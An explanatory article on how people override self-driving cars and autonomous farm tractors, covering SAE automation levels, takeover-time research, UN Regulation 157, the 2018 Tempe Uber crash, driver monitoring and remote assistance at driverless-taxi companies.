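# Human override of driverless cars and autonomous farm machinery

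## What human override means in a car and in a tractor

Some cars and farm tractors now steer, brake and keep to a route with little or no help from anyone on board, but people can still override all of them. Human override means any act by which a person stops, redirects or replaces the machine's own driving. A driver may have to grab the wheel at short notice, an office worker may tell a stuck taxi how to get round roadworks, a farmer may stop a tractor from a phone, and a state agency may order a whole fleet off the freeway. These kinds of override differ greatly in speed and force, and a person who can use one kind often can't use the others.

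Most of the vocabulary for cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. SAE is an engineers' association that writes vehicle standards. J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and defines them using a few basic terms.

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that steers, brakes and watches the road without a human driver. SAE reserves the name for Levels 3 to 5, so a car that steers itself while its driver keeps watch does not have one. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle for use only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. The fallback is whoever or whatever takes charge when the system fails or leaves its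 operational design domain. The minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state to which the system, or a person, brings a vehicle that cannot continue its trip. Depending on what has broken and where, the vehicle can stop in its lane, pull on to the shoulder or drive back to the depot, so some risk can remain.

### Who is the fallback?

At Levels 0, 1 and 2, the fallback is the driver, who is driving the whole time. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both, but the driver still watches the road. If a camera fails and a Level 1 steering feature shuts itself off, the driver has to steer again at once.

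At Level 3 the system does all the driving, including watching the road. The person in the driver's seat may attend to something else but is still the fallback. When the system detects a fault in itself or is about to leave its operational design domain, it issues a transition demand, a request that the person take over within a set time. SAE calls this a "request to intervene", and British law calls the person who must respond the user-in-charge. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the demand. SAE expects the person to be receptive rather than watchful, as someone can notice a ringing telephone without listening for it. The person must also react to some failures that trigger no demand, such as a burst tyre.

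At Level 4, the system handles its own fallback by reaching a minimal risk condition without help, and nobody in the car needs to be awake. A Level 5 system does the same without being limited to an operational design domain, on any road and in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage.

The most important boundary for override is therefore between Levels 3 and 4. Some Level 3 cars can pull over by themselves when the shoulder is clear, but they stay at Level 3 because they cannot do it every time. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, draws a similar line based on whether the person in the seat may have to drive when prompted in order to stay safe, or only in order to reach the destination. If the prompt is only about reaching the destination, the car will park if the person sleeps through it. Sleeping through a safety prompt is more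 dangerous, although many designs could include a last resort that stops the car in its lane with the hazard lights on. SAE does not count that stop as fallback because it happens only after the fallback has failed.

A level describes a feature while it is in use, and one car can offer several features at different levels. It also reflects the manufacturer's intention. SAE concedes that no set of tests can establish a feature's level, and that a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still formally the fallback. Likewise, a Level 4 system stays at Level 4 during a trial with a safety driver, a trained person who watches and is ready to take over, as in London's supervised taxis. The level specifies who should take charge, but whether that person will manage to do so is an empirical question.

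*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a literature in which people treat the SAE levels as a ranking, with the best cars at the top, although SAE says the numbers imply no ranking. The middle of the scale also confuses buyers. In one survey the paper cites, 92 per cent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car before the first Level 3 car had reached the European market. The more serious criticism for override is that the levels treat human control as all or nothing and barely cover a person and a system steering together. That seems right, but the paper also finds that a clearly better scheme is hard to produce. Most of this criticism does not apply to the fallback question, because it concerns one duty and needs no ranking. The joint international version has been under revision since August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions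 for terms related to driving automation systems*, an entry in the project list of DIN, the German standards body.

### Who can override, and how fast

J3016 deals mainly with the system and its users, but police officers and regulators can also override the system. The time available for an override ranges from under a second to several days.

In a car, the person in the driver's seat can take the controls. At Level 2 there may be no warning, so the driver has only the time between noticing a hazard and hitting it. At Level 3 a transition demand normally gives the driver some seconds to take over.

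A passenger does not drive and can at most request a stop. In some vehicles, no other override is available. *NHTSA Exempts Zoox for Driver-free & Steering-Wheel-Free Paid Rides* (Walford, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US road-safety regulator allowed Zoox, which Amazon owns, to charge fares in a vehicle never designed for a human driver. SAE envisages an emergency stop lever for vehicles of this type. The passenger can choose to stop the vehicle, but the driving system controls whether it stops on the shoulder or in its path.

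A remote worker can either advise a vehicle or drive it. In remote assistance, the worker gives advice while the vehicle's own system keeps driving. In SAE's examples, a car cannot get past unexpected roadworks, or has stopped for an object that turns out to be an empty bag. The worker looks through the car's cameras and suggests a path or tells it to carry on. The car is waiting, so a few seconds rarely matter. In remote driving, the worker directly controls steering, braking or speed. Even a fraction of a second matters then, because the worker sees the road late and the car receives the response later still. Engineers call this delay latency. Most US driverless-car companies say their staff only advise, while Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

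Police officers and other emergency workers can direct a car at the roadside, and in California they can now also reach the company responsible for it. Rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026 require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials send electronic orders to clear an area, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Since July, an officer who sees an apparent traffic violation can also issue a notice of noncompliance. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, as the law firm Covington explains in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The 30-second rule can help when a car is blocking a fire engine, but a notice comes too late for that and is useful for preventing later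 violations.

A regulator can override driverless cars by withdrawing permission to operate them. On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities, from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. This is the slowest kind of override and the widest, since the ban came too late for the three cars in the closure but applied to every Waymo in the state.

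### Commands and advice

The machine must comply with some of these acts but not others. Under SAE International's definitions, the system in a Level 1, 2 or 3 car disengages immediately when the person in the driver's seat requests it. At Level 3, this follows from the person's duty to act as the fallback. If the suspension broke and no sensor monitored it, a person who felt the break could not take over unless the system released the controls.

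At Levels 4 and 5, the system may respond to the same request by delaying the handover in the middle of a tight bend, or until it has steered the car out of a convoy too closely spaced for a human to drive in safely. The manufacturer may also leave out the option to take over, to reduce the risk of a crash. So a person in a more capable car can, by design, have less immediate control over it. The safety argument for this is decent, since a badly timed takeover is dangerous, but it assumes that the system is better at timing the handover than the person.

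Remote assistance is strictly advice. Waymo and Zoox both told a US senator's inquiry that their cars can disregard unsafe guidance from staff. The inquiry's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, also cites a finding by federal crash investigators that a Waymo relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and all seven companies in the inquiry refused to disclose how often their staff step in. But it does show that the freedom to reject advice protects other road users only when the system can detect that the advice is wrong. That freedom also means a worker who is right cannot make the car comply, unless the company has also provided a stop command or remote driving. SAE gives a remote driver, unlike an adviser, the authority to overrule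 the system's steering and speed.

A police officer's signal is legally a command, but it has no effect unless the automated driving system recognises it. In SAE's example, an officer gives an instruction over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign. The announcement is one more condition for the system to sense, and does not make the officer a remote driver. The system can fail to recognise such signals. In the second incident behind California's freeway ban, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. An order from the DMV does not depend on the car recognising it, because it is addressed to the company, which can stop sending cars to the freeway.

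### Why a field is different from a road

SAE's levels apply to vehicles on roads. Farm machines have their own standard, *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous machinery, but excludes operation on public roads. SAE defines a vehicle as a machine designed for conveyance on public roads, so a tractor driving itself down a lane between fields would, on a plain reading, fall outside both documents.

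Tractors can also be classified by who or what acts as the fallback. Satellite guidance steers a tractor along a planned line while a driver stays in the cab as the fallback, much as at Level 1. An autonomous tractor works in the field with nobody in the cab, under a person's supervision. It has to be able to stop itself, so it is closer to Level 4, with a field as its operational design domain.

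Speed makes the largest difference. The distance a machine covers before it halts is roughly *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before braking starts and *a* the rate of braking. With a one-second delay, a car at 105 km/h (65 mph) that brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 90 metres. With the same delay, a tractor at 10 km/h, a common pace for heavy field work, needs about 4 metres even if it brakes less than half as hard. A late override is therefore often useless on a freeway but may still be in time in a field. A slow tractor can still be dangerous, because it weighs many tonnes and may be pulling blades or tines.

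A field's boundary is also known in advance. A farmer can map the edge once and mark the ditches, trees and power poles inside it, whereas a road can change overnight, as happened with the closure on Highway 101. Most people near the machine work on the farm and can learn where it is running and how to stop it, but walkers use public footpaths across farmland, and children and dogs wander in.

Stopping is usually safe in a field. A tractor that halts halfway along a row blocks nobody, and the farmer loses some working time. A car that halts in a freeway lane becomes a hazard, so someone or something has to choose where it stops. A plain stop button is therefore enough for most overrides on a farm, but for far fewer on a road. Even on a farm, more than a halt is needed on a steep slope, when dry crop residue catches fire, or when an implement keeps spinning after the wheels have stopped.

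The table gives one current example of each kind. Waymo's level comes from *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026). Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is Level 2 because, despite its name, it still requires constant supervision. The tractor examples come from John Deere, the US manufacturer.

| Case | Fallback | Main override | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised car: a Tesla using "Full Self-Driving" | The driver | Driver steers or brakes; the system must let go | Often a second or two, perhaps with no warning |
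| Driverless taxi: Waymo | The automated driving system | Remote staff advise, and the system may reject the advice; the regulator can withdraw permission | Seconds or minutes for advice; days or longer for a ban |
| Guided tractor: John Deere with AutoTrac steering | The driver in the cab | Driver turns the wheel; guidance lets go | Usually a few seconds at field speed |
| Autonomous tractor: John Deere tillage tractor with an empty cab | The machine, by stopping | Supervisor stops it from a phone or tablet | Seconds to stop it; minutes to decide whether it should restart |

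## Taking over from the driver's seat

In a supervised car or a Level 3 car, the person in the driver's seat must be able to go from watching to driving, sometimes in two or three seconds. Researchers call this a takeover and have run well over a hundred experiments on it. Most participants reach the wheel or the brake quickly, but they take longer to work out what to do, and some are far slower than average.

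### From the warning to stable driving

A takeover starts when the driver learns, from an alarm or from watching the road, that the car needs help. The driver looks up from a phone or newspaper, puts down anything they are holding, takes the wheel and moves a foot to a pedal. Meanwhile, they have to work out why the car needs help, which lanes are free and how fast the car behind is closing. They can sensibly choose between braking and steering only once they know this. Even after they act, the car may weave or slow unevenly for a while before they have it under steady control.

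These steps overlap. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 129 experiments, cites evidence that moving the arms from another task to the wheel takes longer than perceiving and processing the alarm.

A supervised car gives no warning of a stationary lorry that its system has not recognised as an obstacle, so the driver has to notice both the lorry and the car's failure to slow down. Suppose the driver can first tell that the lorry is stationary from 150 metres away. At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres a second, and hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, stops it in 70 metres. That leaves 80 metres, or about 2.6 seconds, to notice, decide and press the brake. The mean takeover time in the Level 2 experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled was 2.1 seconds, so a typical driver would stop with about 13 metres to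 spare. A driver who waits one more second to see whether the car will brake by itself would hit the lorry at about 36 mph.

In a Level 3 car, the transition demand alerts the driver to a problem, provided the system has detected it. But the driver may be reading or watching a film when the demand comes, and so has to shift more attention back to driving. The mean takeover time at Level 3 and above was 2.8 seconds. Part of the difference from Level 2 probably comes from the experiments, which gave Level 3 drivers more time and more absorbing things to do.

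### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

The main international rule for these cars is UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping systems. The United Nations lists it as in force since January 2021, with 57 parties, not including the United States. The regulation covers systems that steer and control speed on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. It first capped their speed at 60 km/h, but the amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h.

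When the system detects an unexpected problem, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, the regulation requires it to immediately demand that the driver take over and switch off any film or game on the car's own screens. It must make the demand more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the system may begin to stop the car, but normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began.

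At 70 mph, the car travels about 125 metres in those four seconds and about 313 metres in the ten. Under the regulation, designers are to aim for braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping at that rate takes another 122 metres and nearly eight seconds. For an event known in advance, such as the exit the driver has to take, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, which at 70 mph means at least 435 metres ahead.

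The system cannot always give the driver ten seconds' notice of an obstacle, because at 70 mph its sensors would have to recognise the obstacle from 313 metres away. When a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the system to brake without waiting for the driver, as hard as it can if necessary. The driver therefore mainly handles situations that allow more time. After a severe fault, however, the system may begin stopping at once, though it must still try to let the driver take over safely.

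The car must also keep checking that the driver could respond. It must issue a demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, each within the last 30 seconds. It then gives a warning and, after 15 seconds of warning, issues a demand. If a driver fell asleep just after passing a check, about 55 seconds could go by before the car began to stop, and at 70 mph it would cover 1.7 kilometres in that time. The delay is tolerable because the system is driving throughout, but the sleeping driver could not take over if needed during that time.

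Drivers can also take over without being asked to by the system, by steering firmly or by braking harder than the system. During an emergency manoeuvre, however, the regulation allows the system to delay switching itself off until the danger of a collision has passed, because a badly timed takeover is dangerous. Delays are allowed at Level 4 for the same reason. SAE's non-binding definition of Level 3 is stricter than the regulation, requiring the system to disengage immediately on request.

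In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved broader rules, the first global regulations for automated driving systems, as reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified governments of one of them, a draft UN Regulation 185, on 30 July. It takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so it cannot bind anyone before the end of January 2027. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from a vehicle-security company, the new rules require the system to verify that the person is ready before it hands over control, and to stop the car if nobody responds. A drafting change listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) suggests that one of the checks is whether the person is looking at the area relevant to driving. Until the new regulation takes effect, the timetable in Regulation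 157 applies.

### How long people take

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. They measured each time from the alarm, or the event that called for action, to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds. The lowest group average was 0.69 seconds. The highest was 19.79 seconds, in an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

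Holding a phone or tablet added about 1.3 seconds to takeover time in experiments that compared the two conditions directly. Closed eyes added 1.2 seconds, though only a few studies tested this. Drivers took over about 1.4 seconds faster with an alarm they could hear or feel than with one they could only see, but this finding also comes from few studies. They were one second faster the second time they took over than the first. Age made no consistent difference, perhaps because older drivers made up for slower reactions with more caution.

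The paper's statistical model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so each factor multiplies the time. With *T*₀ as the baseline time and *b* as the coefficient for a factor, the predicted time is *T* = *T*₀ × e^*b*. The baseline time is 2.15 seconds, for an urgent takeover in a Level 3 car with an audible alarm, a hands-free visual task and no traffic to consider. A handheld device has a coefficient of 0.231, which multiplies the time by 1.26 and gives 2.71 seconds. With no urgency, the predicted time is 3.43 seconds.

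Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time. They check the mirrors and shift in the seat before taking the wheel, so a slow takeover may be a careful one. Average takeover times from emergencies are therefore a poor guide to how drivers behave in routine handovers, and vice versa.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied routine handovers with no impending emergency. In a simulator, 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system until it prompted them to drive. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), drivers at a simulated 70 mph needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. Those reading were slower and varied more. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in the time the slowest driver took. Under Regulation 157's timetable, a driver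 that slow could find the car already stationary, since a stop that began ten seconds after the prompt would be over at about eighteen seconds.

Eriksson and Stanton concluded that designers should plan for the whole range of drivers instead of the average. The case for this is strong because crashes come from the drivers who are slowest to take over. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their own averages cannot show how much time is safe. Some of the experiments they pooled left out people who never responded, which makes the averages look better than they should.

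Nearly all of this work took place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Figures from real cars are lower. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers. That average is not a reliable figure for ordinary drivers, because the people in those cars were test drivers whose job was to watch the road.

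| Event | Seconds | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover by manufacturers' test drivers | 1.14 | 36 m |
| Average across the experiments in Zhang and colleagues | 2.72 | 85 m |
| Latest moment for a stronger warning under Regulation 157 | 4 | 125 m |
| Earliest normal start of an automatic stop under Regulation 157 | 10 | 313 m |
| Slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton | 25.7 | 804 m |

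### Why touching the wheel is not control

Part of the confusion about takeover times comes from researchers measuring them to different endpoints. Liang and colleagues found two in use. Some researchers stop timing when the driver is physically ready, for instance with the hands back on the wheel. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than a tenth of the way. The first measure hardly changes between situations, probably because grabbing the wheel is close to a reflex. It doesn't show whether the driver has understood the scene or has merely been startled.

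The second measure is better, but a driver who steers two degrees may be steering in the wrong direction. In several of the experiments in the 2019 review, drivers who had little time or a demanding task responded quickly but dangerously, braking or swerving violently, so a very short takeover time can be a bad sign.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) studied what happens after the driver's first input. In a simulator, 57 drivers each went through nine takeovers at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. While the car drove itself, the driver tracked a blue box on a screen and pressed a button when it returned to an earlier position, a standard way of loading the memory. Three beeps and a message then warned of a crash seven seconds ahead. The driver had to take control, pull out, pass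 the wreck and return to the right-hand lane.

Traffic had the largest effect. Drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision with 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre than on an empty road, although they had the same seven seconds. The memory task also brought them closer to a collision, but had no significant effect on how hard they braked or steered. Safety and comfort were best when drivers had about five or six seconds left after their first deliberate input. Adding this to the 2.7-second average from the 2019 review gives roughly eight or nine seconds. By that standard, the seven seconds common in experiments look short, and the UN's ten look adequate for an average driver but not for a slow one.

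The drivers in this experiment knew that an alarm was coming, had practised for ten minutes and had let the car drive for no more than a minute before each request. People would presumably do worse after an hour of uneventful automated driving on a motorway. An older simulator study, *Transition to manual* by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over, in which time a car at 70 mph travels more than a kilometre.

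The 2025 review found that results improve as drivers get more time than they need, but worsen if the alarm comes much too early, because drivers take it for a false alarm and relax. Liang and colleagues would like cars to predict how long each driver will need and add a margin to suit the traffic. The idea is sensible, but nobody can yet make that prediction reliably for a driver who is, for example, half asleep.

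Regulation 157 already requires more than a hand on the wheel. If a driver responds to a demand to take over only by taking hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example because the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead or the mirrors. Checking the driver's gaze is the closest a camera can get to checking whether the driver has understood the situation.

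### Bainbridge's ironies

The experiments above mostly tested people called back by an alarm. Drivers of supervised cars have the harder task of watching continuously while nothing happens. The classic argument that people are badly suited to this comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about operators in control rooms and on flight decks.

Bainbridge starts from the designer's view that the human operator is unreliable and should be replaced where possible. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with an odd collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The two main ones are monitoring whether the automatic system is working and taking over when it isn't.

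People do badly at both taking over from an automatic system and monitoring it, for different reasons. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, so an operator who has spent months watching may have become a beginner again. It also requires a current picture of what the plant is doing, which operators build up by controlling it and cannot assemble in a few seconds. By the time a person has to act, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so the job calls for more skill than normal operation. Monitoring requires the person to check a system that was installed because it did the job better than they did. It also requires sustained attention, and laboratory research from the 1940s onwards found that even motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

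By this argument, better technology may not solve the problem, because a more reliable system gives the operator less practice and more reason to stop watching. Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training. In slides on regulating Level 2 cars, Bocharov (2021) also warns that a system can be so good that the driver stops supervising it properly.

Road studies support this, though the best of them were small. Reagan and colleagues, in *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), lent cars to 20 people in Massachusetts. Ten had a Volvo that could steer itself within its lane while the driver supervised. After a month, those drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or letting go of the wheel, as at the start.

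Crash records also show that many failures of supervision had little to do with reaction time. When the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it had enough data on 109 crashes to judge when the hazard became visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before impact. In five seconds at 70 mph, a car travels twice the distance it needs to brake to a halt. The data cover only crashes, so they cannot show how often supervision fails.

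Bainbridge's argument only partly applies to Level 3. Drivers at that level do not have to watch the road, so the vigilance problem largely goes away, but they can still lose skill and lack a clear picture of the scene when they take over. Most car owners still do some of the driving on every trip, while control-room operators in a highly automated plant do not regularly run it by hand, so skill loss is probably a smaller worry for now than attention.

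### The crash in Tempe

The best-documented failure of human supervision involved a trained safety driver. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

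The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at about 44 mph. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was crossing into the car's path. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point to stop the car from braking violently at false alarms, and assumed that the safety driver would deal with a real one. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

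The safety driver had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact and reached the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, so that the two would not interfere with each other.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have been able to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. At 44 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 57 metres to stop, so the driver had to start reacting roughly three seconds before impact to stop in time. The alarm sounded when the car was about four metres away, too late for any driver to react.

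The board found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber for inadequate safety procedures, poor oversight of its safety drivers, and doing too little about drivers' tendency to become complacent when using automation. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. A camera pointed at the driver, but managers rarely looked at the footage. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber faced no criminal charge.

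The crash fits Bainbridge's account closely. Uber had left the hardest cases to a person who had spent most of the evening with nothing to do, and had designed its software to depend on her when its own perception failed. A dull job does not excuse watching television at the wheel, but a system has a design fault if it is safe only when nobody gets bored.

### Can a camera keep drivers attentive?

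Carmakers mainly use driver monitoring to address Bainbridge's concern that people can't be relied on to keep watch. Older systems detect only whether a hand is turning the wheel slightly. Newer ones use a camera to track the driver's eyes and head, and can sound an alarm when the driver looks away from the road. If Uber's camera had been connected to such an alarm, the Tempe driver would have heard it many times before the crash.

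Reminders can keep drivers watching the road without ensuring that they take over in time. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested 106 drivers on a test track in cars with highly reliable but imperfect supervised automation. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car then headed for a stationary car or a large bag and did not respond to it. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the obstacle while looking straight at it, even though the researchers had told them about the system's limits. They had seen the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it, and they realised too late that it wouldn't.

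So monitoring can stop drivers from looking away, which is one cause of late overrides, but leave another cause in place. More than a quarter of the drivers crashed, a very high rate for people whom a camera would have classed as attentive. The event was staged on a track, where people may trust the organisers to keep them safe, so I would not expect the same rate on a public road.

Drivers also learn how to stop the alarm. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published a study in 2024 in which 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They set off 3,858 attention reminders in total. After the first week, the number of reminders that escalated fell by 64 per cent because people responded sooner. The alarm had changed their behaviour, but drivers can also respond with a quick nudge of the wheel between glances at a phone. Earlier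 that year, IIHS had rated 14 supervised systems on how well they guard against misuse and found only one acceptable.

Regulators have had mixed results with stronger reminders to drivers. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars to add more reminders to Autopilot. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked, because crashes had continued. In Europe, supervised cars come under a separate rule, UN Regulation 171, which leaves responsibility with the driver however much of the steering the car does. The rule grew out of UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Regulation on uniform provisions* (2024), and the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) lists it as in force.

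### What drivers can buy in late 2026

Carmakers sell hands-off systems, which are Level 2 but don't require the driver to hold the wheel, and eyes-off systems, which are Level 3.

Eyes-off systems are rare in Europe and the United States. Mercedes-Benz sold the best-known one, Drive Pilot, which worked at up to 95 km/h on German motorways and up to 40 mph on some freeways in California and Nevada. It gave drivers ten seconds to respond to a request to take over, during which a car at its top German speed would travel about 264 metres. In early 2026 the company left it out of the revised S-Class, after weak demand and high costs, and turned to a supervised system. BMW launched an eyes-off system in Germany in 2024 for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h.

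Hands-off systems are much more common. General Motors sells Super Cruise and Ford sells BlueCruise, both of which work on mapped highways and use a camera to watch the driver's eyes. Ford's system also works on British motorways. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" handles city streets, junctions and traffic lights as well as highways, and a cabin camera checks that the driver is looking ahead. It is still Level 2, but Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in December 2025 that the latest version would let drivers text at the wheel, depending on the surrounding traffic. Texting while driving is illegal in most US states, and drivers holding a phone were slower to take over in the takeover experiments.

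## Remote assistance and remote driving

A driverless taxi has nobody on board who can take the wheel, so the person who helps when it gets stuck usually works in an office, often hundreds of miles away. Unlike safety drivers, remote workers at most companies deal with a car only when its system requests help, so they avoid the long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge thought people were bad at. But they haven't watched what led up to the request, and they have a few seconds to make sense of a street they may never have seen.

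Few people outside the industry knew much about this work until February 2026, when Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent questions to seven companies. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, replied in Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox also sent letters. The replies are the companies' own accounts. Only Waymo reported an outside audit of its remote assistance, which the certification firm TÜV SÜD carried out in 2025.

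### One request from start to finish

Suppose a Waymo comes up behind a removal van that fills its lane. The driving system slows or stops the car and requests help, but keeps control of the steering and brakes. Waymo's software passes the request to an available worker whom the company has certified for that type of question. An easy request might be to check whether a passenger has left the car dirty, and a harder one to suggest a path round an obstacle. The worker looks at the scene, enters an answer and is then free to help another car.

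The system keeps working on the problem while it waits for an answer, and Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that it resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. If an answer arrives, the system checks it against current sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it. In a video that Waymo cites, a worker suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter its path. Once the road clears, the car reverses to make room, the worker proposes rejoining the lane, and the car does so. Waymo gives the average time from request to answer only as "a matter of seconds."

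Waymo's system also sends some requests when it could confidently go ahead without help, which the company treats as an extra safety check. These requests cause few problems on an ordinary day, but they caused trouble when many cars sent them at once.

The other companies that only give their cars advice do so in similar ways. Zoox's workers can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see the system's planned next action. At May Mobility, the car proposes a manoeuvre outside the behaviour the company has approved in advance, and the worker approves it or suggests another. Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

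Only Motional gave figures on how the work is changing. In 2022, about 90 per cent of its remote interactions involved steering round unusual stationary obstacles. That share has fallen to about 6 per cent as the cars have become better at changing lanes. The figures suggest that software takes over routine problems first and leaves people with the odd ones, much as Bainbridge predicted for control rooms. They don't establish that Motional's cars need less help overall, because the company gave shares and no totals.

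Remote workers also help after crashes. In Santa Monica, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a worker in Novi, Michigan, rang 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

### A wrong answer in Austin

A car can catch bad or outdated advice when its sensors detect something in the suggested path, such as the cyclist in Waymo's video. Other advice is harder to check. The clearest example so far is the school bus case in Austin, Texas, which the NTSB is investigating as HWY26FH007. The board published its preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

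At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was driving east on East Oltorf Street towards a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up pupils. The bus was flashing red lights and had extended its two stop arms, the hinged signs that require other traffic to wait. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's system sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had gone by, a worker in Novi answered "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus with its stop arms still out. The car behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

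The car had stopped correctly, and a worker's answer set it moving again. The NTSB has not yet explained why the system accepted the answer. The prompt suggests that the system asked because it had not established whether the signals were active, and therefore had no firm finding that contradicted the worker's "No".

Markey's office asked whether the worker held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown them an outdated picture. A slow connection looks unlikely to be the cause, because the worker was in Michigan, one of the two states where Waymo has its faster US centres, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove past. A hurried or careless look at the image would explain the mistake better. Waymo measures its workers on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage haste, though nobody has shown that it did here. The company withdraws a worker's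 certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining.

Waymo had already had a software problem with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company reported that some cars would stop for a bus and then drive on while its lights were still on or its stop arm was still out. Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the East Oltorf Street incident.

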